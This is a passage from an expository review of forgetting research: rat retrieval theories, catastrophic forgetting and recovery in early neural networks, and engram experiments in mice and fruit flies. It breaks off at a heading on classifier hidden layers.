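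The same paper offers a more exact alternative, in which the animal estimates which hidden situation is causing what it experiences. It weights each earlier trial by 1 divided by the time since that trial. In a simplified case, a rat has one session of shocks on Monday and an equally long session of harmless tones on Tuesday. On Wednesday the weights are 1/2 for the dangerous situation and 1 for the harmless one, so the rat gives danger a probability of one-third. Thirty days after the harmless session, the weights are 1/31 and 1/30, and the probability has risen to 49%. The fear partly returns because the two sessions are now almost equally long ago.

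### When contexts blur together

Bouton's account also faces the paradox that Riccio and colleagues had raised against Spear's, which is that animals forget the details of a place. A rat shocked in a black box, for example, may be calm in a gray one the next day but afraid in both a month later.

In 1999, Bouton, Nelson and Rosas suggested that losing such details is itself a retrieval failure. In their view, the context changes as time passes, so the rat can no longer retrieve the exact color of the box and treats similar boxes alike. If they were right, moving an animal to new surroundings soon after training should blur its memory for details, as a long delay does.

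That would explain why details fade, but it would not make a change of room more likely to cause forgetting after a long delay. The theory then has to rely mostly on time itself or on changes inside the animal, which are the hardest cues for an experimenter to restore.

### Why losing access might be useful

In 1997 Philipp Kraemer and Jonathan Golding argued that some forgetting helps an animal cope with change, whereas researchers had usually treated forgetting as a fault, whatever they thought caused it. Suppose a rat learns that food is in the black arm of a maze, and the experimenter then moves the food to the white arm. The rat has to stop acting on the old memory. A rat that suppresses the memory instead of erasing it can adjust quickly if the food moves back, because it doesn't have to learn the old location again from scratch.

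Kraemer and Golding thought a long delay should change which memory the rat acts on. The day after the food moves to the white arm, the rat has good reason to choose that arm. After two months away from the maze, it has little reason to trust either memory, so it makes sense to try both arms. Kraemer and Golding therefore saw the rat's declining preference for the white arm as a sensible response to uncertainty, whereas psychologists had called it proactive interference and treated it as a failure of memory.

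Some researchers expected that when two memories compete, the more important one would gain the advantage over time. Rats that have often drunk a flavored liquid safely are slow to avoid it after it is paired with illness, but they may avoid it much more if the experimenter waits days or weeks before testing them. They learned nothing new about the illness during the delay, so they must already have learned more than an early test would show. This is evidence against the explanation that their earlier safe experience kept them from learning about the illness properly.

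Kraemer and Golding proposed one rule under which two memories become equal and another under which the important one dominates. Together these rules can explain a wide range of results, and both were devised to fit existing findings. Their argument also explains why an animal would suppress memories more convincingly than why it would keep them forever. An old memory is useful only if the old situation might return, so an animal could benefit from completely losing some memories of situations that never do.

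## Forgetting in the first trained networks, 1987 to 1999

An artificial network can be left for years while nothing else changes, which is impossible with a living animal. Its weights are numbers in a file that change only when a program changes them, so after ten years it would give the same answers as on the day training ended. Ordinary networks therefore have no equivalent of the passive decay that Thorndike described, and when one forgets, the natural explanation is interference from other training.

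Researchers can add decay to a network on purpose. In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, Hinton and Plaut (1987) gave each connection a second, temporary weight that shrank by 1% after every training step. Even this decay depended on the number of steps rather than elapsed time, and the network's long-term knowledge stayed in ordinary weights that did not shrink.

Researchers knew from the start that new training would do some harm to old knowledge, since a network uses the same weights for old and new material. According to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024), Hinton and his colleagues guessed in 1986 that the harm might be mild. Learning something new takes many small changes to the weights, and they thought the effects of these changes on old knowledge might mostly cancel out.

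### Sums and word lists

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed in 1989 that the effects do not cancel out. They trained a small network to add. It had 28 input units, 24 output units and a layer of 50 *hidden units* between them. Each digit switched on three adjacent input units, so neighboring digits had similar inputs. For example, 1 and 2 shared two of their three units. For the input "1 + 3", the network had to produce "04".

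McCloskey and Cohen first taught the network the 17 sums that add 1 to a digit or a digit to 1, until it made no mistakes. They then trained it only on the sums with a 2. After a single pass through the new sums, it got 57% of the old ones right, and after two passes 30%. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, reports that its score fell to 20% within five passes, 1% after ten and zero after 15.

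McCloskey and Cohen also trained a network on paired lists like those Barnes and Underwood had used with people. People had forgotten the first list gradually as they practiced the second, but the network's memory of the first list collapsed. They called the forgetting "catastrophic" because it was so much worse than anything in the human data.

Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same problem in networks that had to recognize items. When trained on items one after another, these networks quickly forgot even those they had learned well. With further learning, their ability to tell studied items from new ones either got worse or went up and down, whereas people generally get better at this the more they study. Ratcliff tried several network designs and item sizes, so the problem did not come from one particular choice of design or size.

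The same network can learn both the old and the new material if a trainer mixes them together from the beginning, so the networks did not forget simply because they were too small. Some setting of the weights works for both, but training on the new material alone does not lead to it.

Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, objected that the arithmetic test was unrealistic, because teachers don't drill children on every sum with a 1 and then drop those sums for good when they get to the 2s. This is a fair point about arithmetic, but it does not explain the result with paired lists, because Barnes and Underwood's subjects also had no practice on the first list while they learned the second.

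### A network with two weights

A network needs only two weights to show how new learning can ruin an old answer, and what may survive. This one has two inputs, one output and no hidden units:

*answer = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂*.

Suppose that it has learned to answer 1 to the input (1, 0), and that its weights are now (1, 0). It then has to learn a new item, the input (0.6, 0.8) with the answer −1. At the moment it answers 0.6 to this input, so its error is −1 − 0.6 = −1.6. One full correction adds the error times the input to the weights:

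*(1, 0) − 1.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.04, −1.28)*.

The network now outputs exactly −1 for the new item. But its output for the old item has dropped from 1 to 0.04, so by any ordinary test it has forgotten the old item.

We can check whether anything is left by comparing this network with one that started with weights of (0, 0) and never learned the old item. After the same lesson, the second network has weights of (−0.6, −0.8) and outputs −0.6 for the old input. Both networks get the old item wrong, but their weights differ. Only the earlier learning could have caused that difference, so a trace of the old item has survived.

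The trace also produces savings. Suppose both networks are now trained on the old item, and each correction removes half of the remaining error. The network that had learned the item before comes within 0.15 of the right answer after three corrections, while the other takes four, which gives a savings score of 25%.

The outcome is different if the new item has the same input as the old one, (1, 0), but the answer −1.

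| New item | Network that had learned the old item | Network that never had |
|---|---|---|
| Input (0.6, 0.8), answer −1 | Weights (0.04, −1.28); answers 0.04 to the old input | Weights (−0.6, −0.8); answers −0.6 to the old input |
| Input (1, 0), answer −1 | Weights (−1, 0); answers −1 to the old input | Weights (−1, 0); answers −1 to the old input |

Given the same input, the two networks end up identical. The old item is gone, and no cue or reminder could bring it back, because nothing in the weights distinguishes a network that had learned it from one that never did. Michael Davis had argued that nobody can currently prove such complete loss in an animal, but in this small network it can be confirmed by checking two numbers.

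The example also shows what determines the damage:

*change in the old answer = error on the new item × overlap between the two inputs*.

Multiplying the matching input numbers and adding the results gives the overlap. Here it is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6, so the old answer changes by −1.6 × 0.6 = −0.96. Inputs with nothing in common, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1), have an overlap of 0, so learning one doesn't change the answer to the other. Larger networks with hidden units don't follow this formula exactly, but overlap affects forgetting in them too.

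### Savings

Hetherington and Seidenberg looked for savings in the arithmetic network. Their copy of it showed much the same collapse. On average, the number of old sums it answered correctly fell from all 16 to 8.6 after one pass through the sums with a 2, and to 2.8 after five. (They had dropped a duplicate from each set.) They then trained the network on the forgotten 1s together with sums it had never seen, the 3s. If no trace of the 1s had remained, the network should have learned both sets at the same rate.

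The network got 12.5% of the 1s right before retraining, 86.3% after three passes and 97.5% after five. This was not yet evidence of savings, because over those five passes it did about as well on the 3s, which were new. Over the first 25 passes, however, the network made significantly fewer errors on the 1s than on the 3s, averaged over ten runs.

To check whether the 1s were simply easier to learn than the 3s, Hetherington and Seidenberg trained fresh networks on both sets from the start, and found no reliable difference. This control is good but imperfect, because the networks in the main experiment had also learned the 2s, which might have prepared them better for the 1s than for the 3s. The closest comparison would have been a network that had learned only the 2s before starting on the other two sets. Still, 1 and 3 are equally similar to 2 in the network's code, so there is no obvious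 reason why learning the 2s would have favored either set.

They also tried a much larger network that turned the spelling of a word into its pronunciation. It had learned 2,897 words, including "tint". Twenty training steps on "pint", which looks like "tint" but has a different vowel, made its pronunciation of "tint" worse. After two more steps on "tint", the pronunciation was better than it had been before the training on "pint". Hetherington and Seidenberg called these two steps "reminding" trials, but each one supplied the correct pronunciation and adjusted the weights. Without a comparison word that the network had never learned, the recovery could have been ordinary learning.

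A small amount of such practice can prevent the collapse. In another simulation, Hetherington and Seidenberg introduced new sums while gradually phasing out the old ones, as an arithmetic textbook does. The network still got 91% of the 1s right 35 passes after it had last practiced them, with 2,730 trials on other sums in between. Campbell and Jaynes's rats had similarly kept an early fear when given one shock a week. Mixing old examples into new training is now called *replay*. It works whether it refreshes a weakened trace or stops the trace from weakening, so its success is weak evidence of what happens to old knowledge without it.

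French adds that savings do not always appear. Later researchers found cases in which networks had forgotten more deeply and did not relearn quickly.

### Restoring the whole by relearning a part

Hinton and Plaut had already found stronger evidence that old knowledge survives. Their network learned 100 associations, each linking a random string of ten zeros and ones to another random string. It then learned five new associations, which damaged its memory of the old ones. When Hinton and Plaut retrained it on 50 of the original 100, the other 50 improved too, at first nearly as much as the practiced ones. This happened even when the network practiced only ten.

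The strings were random, so the practiced associations contained no information about the others. That makes this a better test than relearning, in which the trainer supplies the answers the network is supposed to have kept.

Hinton and Plaut explained that every association depends on many weights, each of which is shared by many associations. Relearning some associations pushes the weights back toward their old values, which helps restore the others. Suppose the two-weight network has learned two items, with weights of (1, 0) that give 1 for the input (1, 0) and 0.6 for the input (0.6, 0.8). A disturbance then changes the weights to (1.5, 0.5), and the outputs become 1.5 and 1.3. One full correction on the input (0.6, 0.8) moves the weights to (1.08, −0.06). This restores the correct output for that input and also lowers the other output from 1.5 to 1.08, close to its correct value of 1,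 without any retraining on that item.

Relearning one item does not always help the other. If the weights had ended up at (1.5, −0.5), the same lesson would have moved the other answer from 1.5 to 1.56, slightly further from the correct value. Stone and Jupp (2007) calculated in *Free-Lunch Learning* that, in a network with two weights, relearning one item helps the other in 68% of cases on average.

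The odds are better in a larger network, because many small benefits add up. Hinton and Plaut calculated that, for random strings of zeros and ones, practicing one association initially helps each of the others about a quarter as much as direct practice would. Count the help from direct practice as 1 unit. If the network practices 50 associations, each unpracticed one gets 50 × 0.25 = 12.5 units. Each practiced one gets 1 unit from its own practice and 49 × 0.25 = 12.25 from the rest, for a total of 13.25. The unpracticed associations should therefore improve 94% as fast as the practiced ones (12.5/13.25). This prediction agreed well with their simulations of networks without hidden units. The benefit shrinks as retraining continues.

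Part of the improvement could have another explanation. Hinton and Plaut measured how far the outputs were from the right values, and almost any sensible training might reduce that distance a little, for example by making extreme outputs less extreme. A network that had never learned the other 50 associations might then improve on them too. Earlier experiments that gave reminders to amnesic rats had the same problem.

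Atkins and Murre (1998), in *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models*, dealt with this by distinguishing *recovery*, which depends on having learned the items originally, from *generalization*, which does not. In networks with hidden units, they found recovery without any generalization. Across learning conditions, the amount of recovery varied with how far the weights moved back toward their old values. This is fairly direct evidence that the practiced items restore a surviving trace.

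Stone and Jupp later proved that the effect must occur in simple networks without hidden units if forgetting consists of random changes to the weights. If such a network has learned as many items as it has weights, relearning half of them removes, on average, half of the error on the rest. The larger the network, the more certain some benefit is. They called this "free-lunch learning". Stone had reported something like it in people, though not every study of people has found it. The participants learned where the letters were on an unusual keyboard, forgot some of them, and remembered more of the others after relearning a few.

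The proof depends on how the network forgot. *Falling towards Forgetfulness: Synaptic Decay Prevents Spontaneous Recovery of Memory* shows that relearning some items makes the others worse if the weights have shrunk toward zero. Random changes to the weights shift the answers to similar inputs in similar directions, so correcting one tends to correct the other. When all the weights shrink, the error on each item depends on its original answer. If the original answers are unrelated, correcting one item shifts the answers to the others at random, which on average increases their errors.

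### Recovery while learning something else

Harvey and Stone (1995), in *Unicycling Helps Your French*, asked whether old knowledge could recover without practice on any of it. They taught a network the same size as Hinton and Plaut's 100 random associations, then five new ones that interfered with the first 100. Finally, they trained it on five more associations, unrelated to all the earlier ones, while tracking its performance on the original 100.

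After one pass through the last five associations, the network did better on the original ones in 241 of 380 runs (63%). After five passes, fewer than half of the runs were still better than before. In a second experiment, Harvey and Stone replaced the interfering associations with random changes to the weights. Performance improved in 248 of 380 runs (65%) after one pass, and more than half were still better after 50 passes.

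Harvey and Stone give a geometric explanation for why learning something unrelated should help at all. Each possible setting of the weights is a point in a space with one dimension for every weight. A stands for the settings that work for the original associations. Forgetting moves the network from A to some other point, B, and the last round of training moves it toward a third point, C.

In a space with thousands of dimensions, two directions chosen at random are almost always close to perpendicular, so the lines from A to B and from A to C meet at roughly a right angle. If B is 3 units from A and C is 4 units from A, then as the network moves straight from B to C, its distance from A falls from 3 to 2.4 before rising to 4. While the distance is falling, performance on the original associations improves merely because the route passes near the old weights at A.

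By this argument, nearly every run should have improved at first, but only about two-thirds did. Harvey and Stone pointed out that training does not follow a straight line, and that the interfering associations may not push the weights in a random direction. Being closer to A also does not guarantee better answers. French describes "weight cliffs", places where a tiny change in the weights ruins what a network has learned.

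The evidence is also thinner than 380 runs suggests. All of them started from the same 100 associations and reused the same 20 sets of new ones, so they were not independent. The published counts show how often the network improved but not by how much, and Stone and Jupp later described such recoveries as usually small and short-lived. Hinton suggested to Harvey and Stone that training might only have made the outputs less extreme, and they had no control for this. Their result resembles the spontaneous recovery of an extinguished response, but it needs further training, whereas a rat needs only a rest. A network left alone would never recover. (In 2026, Palit, Draye and colleagues, in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, reported a clearer recovery during training on new facts alone, in language models.)

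### Overlapping representations

French concluded that catastrophic forgetting comes mainly from overlap between the representations of old and new items in a network's hidden layers. If "1 + 3" and "2 + 3" activate many of the same hidden units, then correcting the weights for one disturbs the answer to the other. The solution is to make the patterns more distinct. His own method did this by slightly raising the activity of the busiest hidden units at each training step and lowering that of the rest, so that each item came to depend on only a few units. This greatly reduced forgetting as long as there were not too many items.

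Networks with very little overlap between patterns forget less, but they tend to generalize poorly, because applying learning to new cases depends on similar inputs producing similar patterns. They would also be less likely to recover old knowledge. In Hinton and Plaut's analysis, if the inputs for two items do not overlap, learning one does not harm the other, but practicing one does not help the other either.

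Prior experience also reduces forgetting. French describes work by McRae and Hetherington in which a network first learned a large sample of material with regular patterns, then learned new items of the same kind without catastrophic forgetting. This may partly explain why people did so much better than McCloskey and Cohen's network, since an adult who memorizes a word list has been using words for decades, while the network started with random weights.

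In 1995, Anthony Robins found a way to protect a network's old knowledge even when the original examples are no longer available. He fed random inputs into a trained network, recorded its outputs, and mixed these input-output pairs into the new training. The pairs reduced forgetting considerably, even though none was an item the network had learned, because together they roughly captured how the network responded to inputs in general.

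McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, proposed that the brain avoids the problem by dividing learning between two regions. The hippocampus stores new experiences quickly, then passes them to the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, which learns slowly and can fit them in among older knowledge. French favored a similar arrangement for artificial networks, with one part for new material and another for long-term storage, though he did not think anyone had shown it was the only solution.

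French also wondered whether animals ever forget catastrophically, and described an experiment in which rats pressed a lever for food that became available after 40 seconds. They learned to press fastest at about that time. When the wait changed to 8 seconds they adjusted, and when it changed back to 40 they took just as long to adjust again. French took this lack of savings as a sign that learning the 8-second wait had wiped out the memory of the 40-second one. Rats that had learned both waits together could later switch between them quickly.

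But adjusting from 40 seconds to 8 may be easier than adjusting from 8 to 40, so the two times are hard to compare. A better test would have included rats that had learned only the 8-second wait before switching to the 40-second one. The rats may also have kept the old memory but had no cue that it applied again.

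## Forgotten memories in the brains of mice and flies, 2012 to 2026

A reminder can fail because the experimenter chose the wrong cue. Since 2012 neuroscientists have been able to test for a memory without using cues. They label the brain cells that are active while a mouse learns something. If the mouse later seems to have forgotten it, they switch those cells on with light and see whether the mouse behaves as if it remembers.

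### Labeling cells and switching them on

The method uses genes such as *c-fos*, which neurons turn on when they have been very active. *How Does the Sparse Memory "Engram" Neurons Encode the Memory* describes one version. Researchers breed mice whose neurons make the protein tTA when *c-fos* is on. They then add a gene for channelrhodopsin, a protein that makes a neuron fire when blue light reaches it. tTA turns this gene on unless the drug doxycycline blocks it. The mice eat food containing doxycycline until shortly before training, and again afterward. Only neurons that were very active while the mice were off the drug make channelrhodopsin, and researchers can later activate them through an optical fiber in the brain. With a different light-sensitive protein, light silences the cells instead.

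In 2012 Xu Liu, Steve Ramirez and their colleagues labeled cells in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus, while mice received shocks in a box. Later, when the mice were in an unrelated place, the researchers shone light on those cells and the mice froze in fear. Guskjolen and Cembrowski write that this surprised almost everyone in the field, because light seemed far too crude to reproduce the brain's natural activity. It may have worked because activating labeled cells in the hippocampus also activates cells in the amygdala and the cortex that took part in the original learning.

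Those mice had not forgotten anything. The next step was to try the method on mice that had.

### Amnesia and infancy

In *Engram cells retain memory under retrograde amnesia* (2015), Ryan, Roy and colleagues taught mice to fear a box and immediately gave them anisomycin, a drug that stops neurons from making new proteins. A day later the mice no longer showed fear in the box. But when the team activated the labeled cells with light, the mice showed all the signs of remembering, according to MIT's *Researchers find lost memories*.

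In the usual theory of consolidation, a new memory needs new proteins to become permanent, so the drug should have kept the mice from storing the memory. In untreated mice, Ryan and colleagues found that the labeled cells had gained stronger connections and more *dendritic spines*, the small outgrowths through which a neuron receives signals from other neurons. The drug prevented both changes, yet light still triggered the fear. The team concluded that a memory can exist without these changes, but that they are needed for natural cues to retrieve it. Roy, Muralidhar and colleagues call such a trace a "silent engram" in *Silent memory engrams as the basis for retrograde amnesia*.

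Guskjolen, Kenney and colleagues (2018), in *Recovery of "Lost" Infant Memories in Mice*, used light to study infantile amnesia. They gave 17-day-old mice shocks in a box. A day later, the young mice froze in the box as much as adults with the same training, but after a month the young mice hardly froze at all. Mice trained at 60 days old still showed strong fear three months later.

The team then labeled the cells that were active while other 17-day-old mice were learning, and put the mice back in the box 15, 30 or 90 days later. They tested 24, 17 and 13 mice at these delays, giving light to some mice in each group and not to others. The mice that received light froze while it was on. The team reports that at 15 days they froze little while it was off. The light was at least as effective after 90 days as after 15.

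Perhaps light in the dentate gyrus simply frightens mice. The team tested this in three ways:

- Twelve mice had the same training but did not receive the drug that makes the labeling work.
- Thirteen mice had cells labeled in their home cage.
- Ten mice had cells labeled in a different, harmless box the day before training.

Light did not make any of these mice freeze, so the fear depended on the cells that had been active during the shocks. *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* describes a similar result in mice trained at 17 days of age and tested at 63 days in a different box. Mice that had visited the training box without being shocked did not freeze under the light.

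### Objections to the light experiments

In *Can Forgetting Be Due to Changes in Engram Cell Plasticity?*, Gisquet-Verrier (2022) argues that activating cells doesn't show that they store a memory, and compares them to muscles. Exercise makes a muscle grow, and stimulating it might reproduce a movement, but the muscle doesn't store a memory of the movement.

The three control experiments partly answer this. Activating cells labeled elsewhere did not produce fear, so the shocks must have left a lasting link between fear and the cells that were active in the box. But another part of the memory could be missing. Suppose learning creates two links, one from the sights and smells of the box to a group of cells, and one from those cells to fear. If the first link disappeared, the mouse would no longer fear the box. Light would still make it freeze, because the researchers labeled the cells during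 training and can activate them directly. The researchers would then be using a record of which cells took part that the mouse's own brain may have lost.

This is a loss of access if the first link counts as a route to the memory, but a partial loss of storage if it counts as the part of the memory that identifies the dangerous place.

Light can also produce memories of things that never happened. *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus* (Ramirez, Tonegawa and Liu, 2014) reviews experiments in which mice encountered something new while light activated cells labeled during an earlier experience. The mice came to associate the two.

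Gisquet-Verrier and Riccio (2016), in *Rehebbilitating Memory*, accept that the memory survived in Ryan's mice but explain the amnesia differently. They propose that the drug causes an unusual internal state that becomes part of the new memory, as chilling seemed to do in the rats Riccio studied in 1975. In several experiments, animals remembered again when they received the same drug again shortly before the test. The drug had prevented the changes in the cells, so this recovery is hard to explain if natural cues need those changes to reach a memory.

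Gisquet-Verrier and Riccio also point out that the drug causes amnesia when animals receive it just after recalling an established memory. By then the cells have changed, and natural cues have just triggered recall. Ryan's explanation would require the drug to undo the earlier changes, which they consider unlikely.

Both sides therefore treat this kind of amnesia as a loss of access. The internal-state explanation is in the tradition of Spear and has good experimental support, but it applies best to amnesia caused by a drug or an injury, and most forgetting happens without either.

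### An object forgotten in two weeks

In *Natural forgetting reversibly modulates engram expression*, O'Leary, Bruckner and colleagues (2024) studied ordinary forgetting using a task that, unusually, involved no shocks. According to *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*, the field's main principles come almost entirely from studies of unpleasant memories.

Each mouse spent ten minutes in an arena with two identical objects. Later, the team replaced one with a new object and watched the mouse for five minutes. As with Bekinschtein's rats, a preference for the new object showed that the mouse remembered the old one. Ten mice tested after a day clearly preferred the new object, but twelve tested after two weeks explored both about equally.

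The team repeated this with mice in which they had labeled active cells in the dentate gyrus, testing 11 after a day and 8 after two weeks. They examined the brains of about four mice from each group. Both groups had about the same number of labeled cells and about the same overall activity in the dentate gyrus during the test. But the share of labeled cells that became active again was about 10 percentage points lower after two weeks. The labeled cells had also lost about 3.5 dendritic spines per 10 micrometers of the branches measured, and the remaining spines were smaller.

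In further experiments the team tried to bring the memory back, block it, or change how long it lasted.

| Treatment | Treated mice | Comparison mice | Did the treated mice recognize the old object? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light activated the labeled cells for 3 minutes just before the test, after the memory had faded | 8 | 11 | Yes, unlike the comparison mice |
| 5 minutes with the original objects in the arena, an hour before the test | 5 | 11 | Yes, unlike the comparison mice |
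| Light silenced the labeled cells during a test after one day | 9 | 10 | No, unlike the comparison mice |
| Housing with tunnels, toys and a running wheel, test after two weeks | 12 | 12 | Yes, unlike the comparison mice |
| Repeated visits to the empty arena, test after one week | 9 | 8 | No, unlike the comparison mice |
| The same visits with the labeled cells silenced | 12 | 10 | Yes, unlike mice that made the visits without silencing |

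The first two results matter most for the question of access, and they have different weaknesses. The light gave the mice no information about the old object, so it could not have taught them what that object looked like. But its effect was barely reliable, with an estimated benefit between 0.002 and 0.34 on the preference scale that Bekinschtein's team also used. The comparison mice received no light, so activating some other group of cells might also have made mice more interested in new things.

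The reminder had a larger effect, between 0.19 and 0.54 on the same scale, but it showed the mice the object they had to recognize. The team checked that untrained mice learn nothing lasting from five minutes with the objects. But a little new learning could still have strengthened a weak trace, as Gold had argued about amnesic rats. After the reminder, more of the original cells became active at the test, which fits retrieval of the old memory but would also happen if the reminder had strengthened it. Together, the two experiments make a fairly good case that much of the memory was still there, because relearning can't easily explain the first result and the second experiment used a natural cue.

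The loss of spines suggests that the trace had still changed. Guskjolen and Cembrowski suggest three ways a memory might survive such a loss. Enough connections may remain to hold the memory, but too few to retrieve it. Or the memory may depend on which cells are connected, while the strength of the connections only affects how easily cues can reach it. Their third and most speculative suggestion is that memories may not be stored in connections at all.

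Recall can also fail when the labeled cells become active as usual. Guskjolen and Cembrowski describe experiments in which this happened to animals when researchers activated unrelated neurons during a test.

### Forgetting as learning that something no longer matters

O'Leary and colleagues think that the mice learned that the objects were no longer relevant. This explains why visits to the empty arena sped up forgetting and why silencing the labeled cells during those visits prevented it. Toys in the home cage may have slowed forgetting by teaching the mice that objects were still worth remembering, although cages with toys also improve brain function in general.

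The team considered a simpler explanation for the effect of the empty arena. After six visits without objects, a mouse might still remember the old object and investigate it because it had reappeared. This remains possible, because mice that made the visits explored both objects more than other mice did.

To describe the forgetting mathematically, the team used the same kind of learning rule that Rescorla and Wagner had used for extinction. In a simplified version, an object's relevance *R* changes on each day without objects by

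*ΔR = −αR*,

where *α* is the speed of learning. For mice in ordinary cages the team estimated *α* at 0.07. If relevance starts at 1, it falls to 0.93 after one day and to about 0.36 after two weeks. For mice with toys the estimate was 0, so relevance stayed the same.

The model fits the forgetting reasonably well, but the fit doesn't show that the memory was inaccessible rather than lost, because a trace that decayed by 7% a day would produce exactly the same curve. The evidence for a loss of access comes from the light and the reminder.

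### The case for storage loss

Other neuroscientists think that the brain does erase memories. Oliver Hardt, Karim Nader and Lynn Nadel revived the decay account in their 2013 article *Decay happens*. In their version, called *active decay*, processes in the brain remove memory traces, rather than the traces simply wearing out. A drug that blocks such a process should therefore make memories last longer.

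Sachser, Santana and colleagues, including Hardt, tested this in *Forgetting of long-term memory requires activation of NMDA receptors* (2016). NMDA receptors are proteins that let calcium into neurons and help strengthen or weaken the connections between them. The team showed rats two identical objects in an arena and later moved one. If the rats remembered the original positions, they would spend more time with the moved object. They did so after one and three days, but not after five or seven.

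Other rats received a drug that blocks NMDA receptors, starting six hours after training. Rats given daily doses of memantine still remembered the positions after seven days. Those given a stronger drug, MK801, remembered them for ten days, the longest delay the team tried. A single early dose of memantine did not help, so the drug had to keep working through the days when rats normally forget. These experiments used six to nine rats per group.

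The team also used bursts of electricity to strengthen connections in the hippocampus of anesthetized rats, which roughly doubled the neurons' response. Three hours later, the response had returned to its original level in four untreated rats but was still about 70% above it in four rats given a drug that blocks one type of NMDA receptor. Sachser and colleagues concluded that a regulated process erases memories by weakening the connections that hold them.

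The experiments show that forgetting needs active NMDA receptors, at least in these tasks. The untreated rats may still have had the memory, but nobody tried to bring it back with a reminder or with light. Animals need NMDA receptors for much of their new learning, so the drugs may have helped the treated rats remember by preventing newer memories from competing with the old one.

Research on a protein called Rac1 has the same problem, because preventing forgetting cannot show whether it would have destroyed the memory or only made it inaccessible. Medina lists Rac1 among the mechanisms of active forgetting, because flies and mice remember for longer when researchers inhibit it and forget sooner when researchers stimulate it. O'Leary and colleagues likewise found that mice remembered the object for two weeks after a drug that inhibits Rac1, and forgot it within a week after repeated doses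 of one that activates it. But they concluded that Rac1 controls access to the memory.

A third argument for storage loss is that new neurons sometimes replace older connections. The dentate gyrus keeps producing neurons after birth, especially in infancy, and they connect to existing cells as they mature. Increasing this production after learning makes animals forget, and Medina reports that suppressing it can preserve memories for up to six weeks. Suppressing it in infant mice also slows the rapid forgetting that Guskjolen and colleagues studied.

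Researchers have used artificial stimulation to recover both the infant memories and memories that mice had forgotten because of new neurons. The new connections may therefore disrupt access to a memory before they destroy the memory, if they destroy it at all.

### True and false memories in flies

Fruit flies have far fewer neurons than mice, so researchers can study the role of individual cell types. In *Creating true and false memories from forgotten information in Drosophila*, Yang, Zattera and colleagues (2026) gave flies 12 electric shocks over one minute while they smelled one odor, then gave them a second odor without shocks. The flies at first avoided the odor paired with shocks, but a day later they no longer did.

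The team then put the flies back in the training chamber and gave them the first odor for a minute, two or three times, without shocks. An hour after three such reminders, the flies avoided the odor as strongly as they had at first. Flies that had smelled both odors but had never received shocks did not avoid it. Each condition had 9 to 11 measurements, each an average from two groups of about 100 flies. Reminders could still work a week after training.

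Relearning is a poor explanation for this recovery. The reminders contained no shocks, so they could not have taught the flies that the odor was dangerous. If anything, they should have taught them that it was safe. Yang and colleagues suggest that exposure without shocks causes extinction only while the memory still controls behavior, because extinction depends on the active trace.

The reminders' effect also depended on context, as Spear's account predicts. The reminders failed in the dark and in a chamber without the electric grid, but still worked at a different temperature.

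Yang and colleagues looked for the hidden memory in the *mushroom body*, the part of the fly brain that stores memories of odors. Right after training, one type of output neuron, which normally makes flies approach odors, responded less to the odor that had come with shocks. Two hours later this difference had disappeared. By six hours, a second type of output neuron responded less to that odor in 12 trained flies than in 13 untrained ones. The second type does not make flies approach or avoid anything, so the team called the change a silent memory trace. After the reminders, the silent trace was no longer detectable, and the first type again responded less to the odor.

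To test whether the silent trace could cause the recovery, the team blocked the silent neurons in untrained flies while they smelled an odor several times. An hour later the flies avoided the odor, so low output from these neurons can lead to avoidance. The result also supports the objection to the light experiments, since an artificial change in brain activity made flies act as if they remembered shocks they had never received. The imaging is better evidence of a surviving memory, because it compared trained and untrained flies without first manipulating those neurons.

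A reminder could also make flies avoid an odor that had never come with shocks. This happened when the team used the second odor as the reminder. It did not happen with a completely new odor, or with the second odor if the flies had first smelled it in a smooth chamber, away from the shocks. The flies must therefore have retained some information about which odors belonged to the original event, rather than remembering only that the chamber was dangerous and fearing any odor they smelled there.

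True and false memories also depended on different neurons. Blocking one pair of dopamine neurons during the reminders prevented the true memory from returning but did not prevent the false one. Blocking another group prevented the false memory. But behavior alone does not show whether a fly that avoids an odor after a reminder has recovered a true memory or formed a false one.

### When recovery stops working

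Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Forgotten memory storage and retrieval in Drosophila*, followed a forgotten memory for longer. They trained flies once with an odor and 90-volt shocks. Once the flies had stopped avoiding the odor, the team retrained them mildly with 30-volt shocks, which taught untrained flies little or nothing. They tested 6 to 9 batches of flies per group at each delay. They also measured whether cells in the mushroom body still responded more to the trained odor than to another. They tried to speed up forgetting in some flies by adding interference training after the first training.

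| Delay | Did mild retraining restore avoidance? | Did the cells still respond more to the trained odor? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days after training | Yes | Not reported |
| 6 days after training | Yes | Not reported |
| 8 days after training | Yes | Yes |
| 20 days after training | No | No |
| 3 days after interference training | Yes | Not reported |
| 8 days after interference training | No | No |

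Mild retraining repeats the original lesson, so it might strengthen a weak trace. When Wang and colleagues reduced a dopamine receptor that flies need to link an odor with a shock, the memory still came back, which suggests that ordinary new learning was not responsible. But recovery required the flies to make new proteins around the time of retraining, so they may have had to rebuild part of the memory to use it.

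The team also found that the odor alone did not bring the memory back, whereas it did in Yang's experiments. The results do not necessarily conflict, because Yang and colleagues presented the odor several times in the training chamber and the two teams used different training procedures.

The order of events in flies is the best direct evidence that access to a memory can fail before storage does. The flies stopped avoiding the odor within a day, but for at least eight days they kept a measurable trace and could recover the memory. By 20 days, the trace was gone and they could no longer recover the memory. Interference sped up this loss, perhaps by making the trace disappear sooner.

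Storage loss is a more likely explanation for the failure at 20 days than a poor choice of reminder, because two different kinds of evidence disappeared together. This is not quite proof, however. Wang and colleagues found that recovery worked less well in flies that were older when they were trained, and 20 days is a long time in a fly's life. Imaging could also miss a very weak trace, or one in another part of the brain.

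Researchers have not followed a forgotten memory in mice to a similar end point. O'Leary's mice had already lost spines when a reminder restored the memory, so the trace may have been weakening while access to it was failing. In the infant mice, light still brought back fear after 90 days, the longest delay tested, so if that memory is ever erased, it happens later than that.

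## What the hidden layers of a classifier keep, 2020 to 2026

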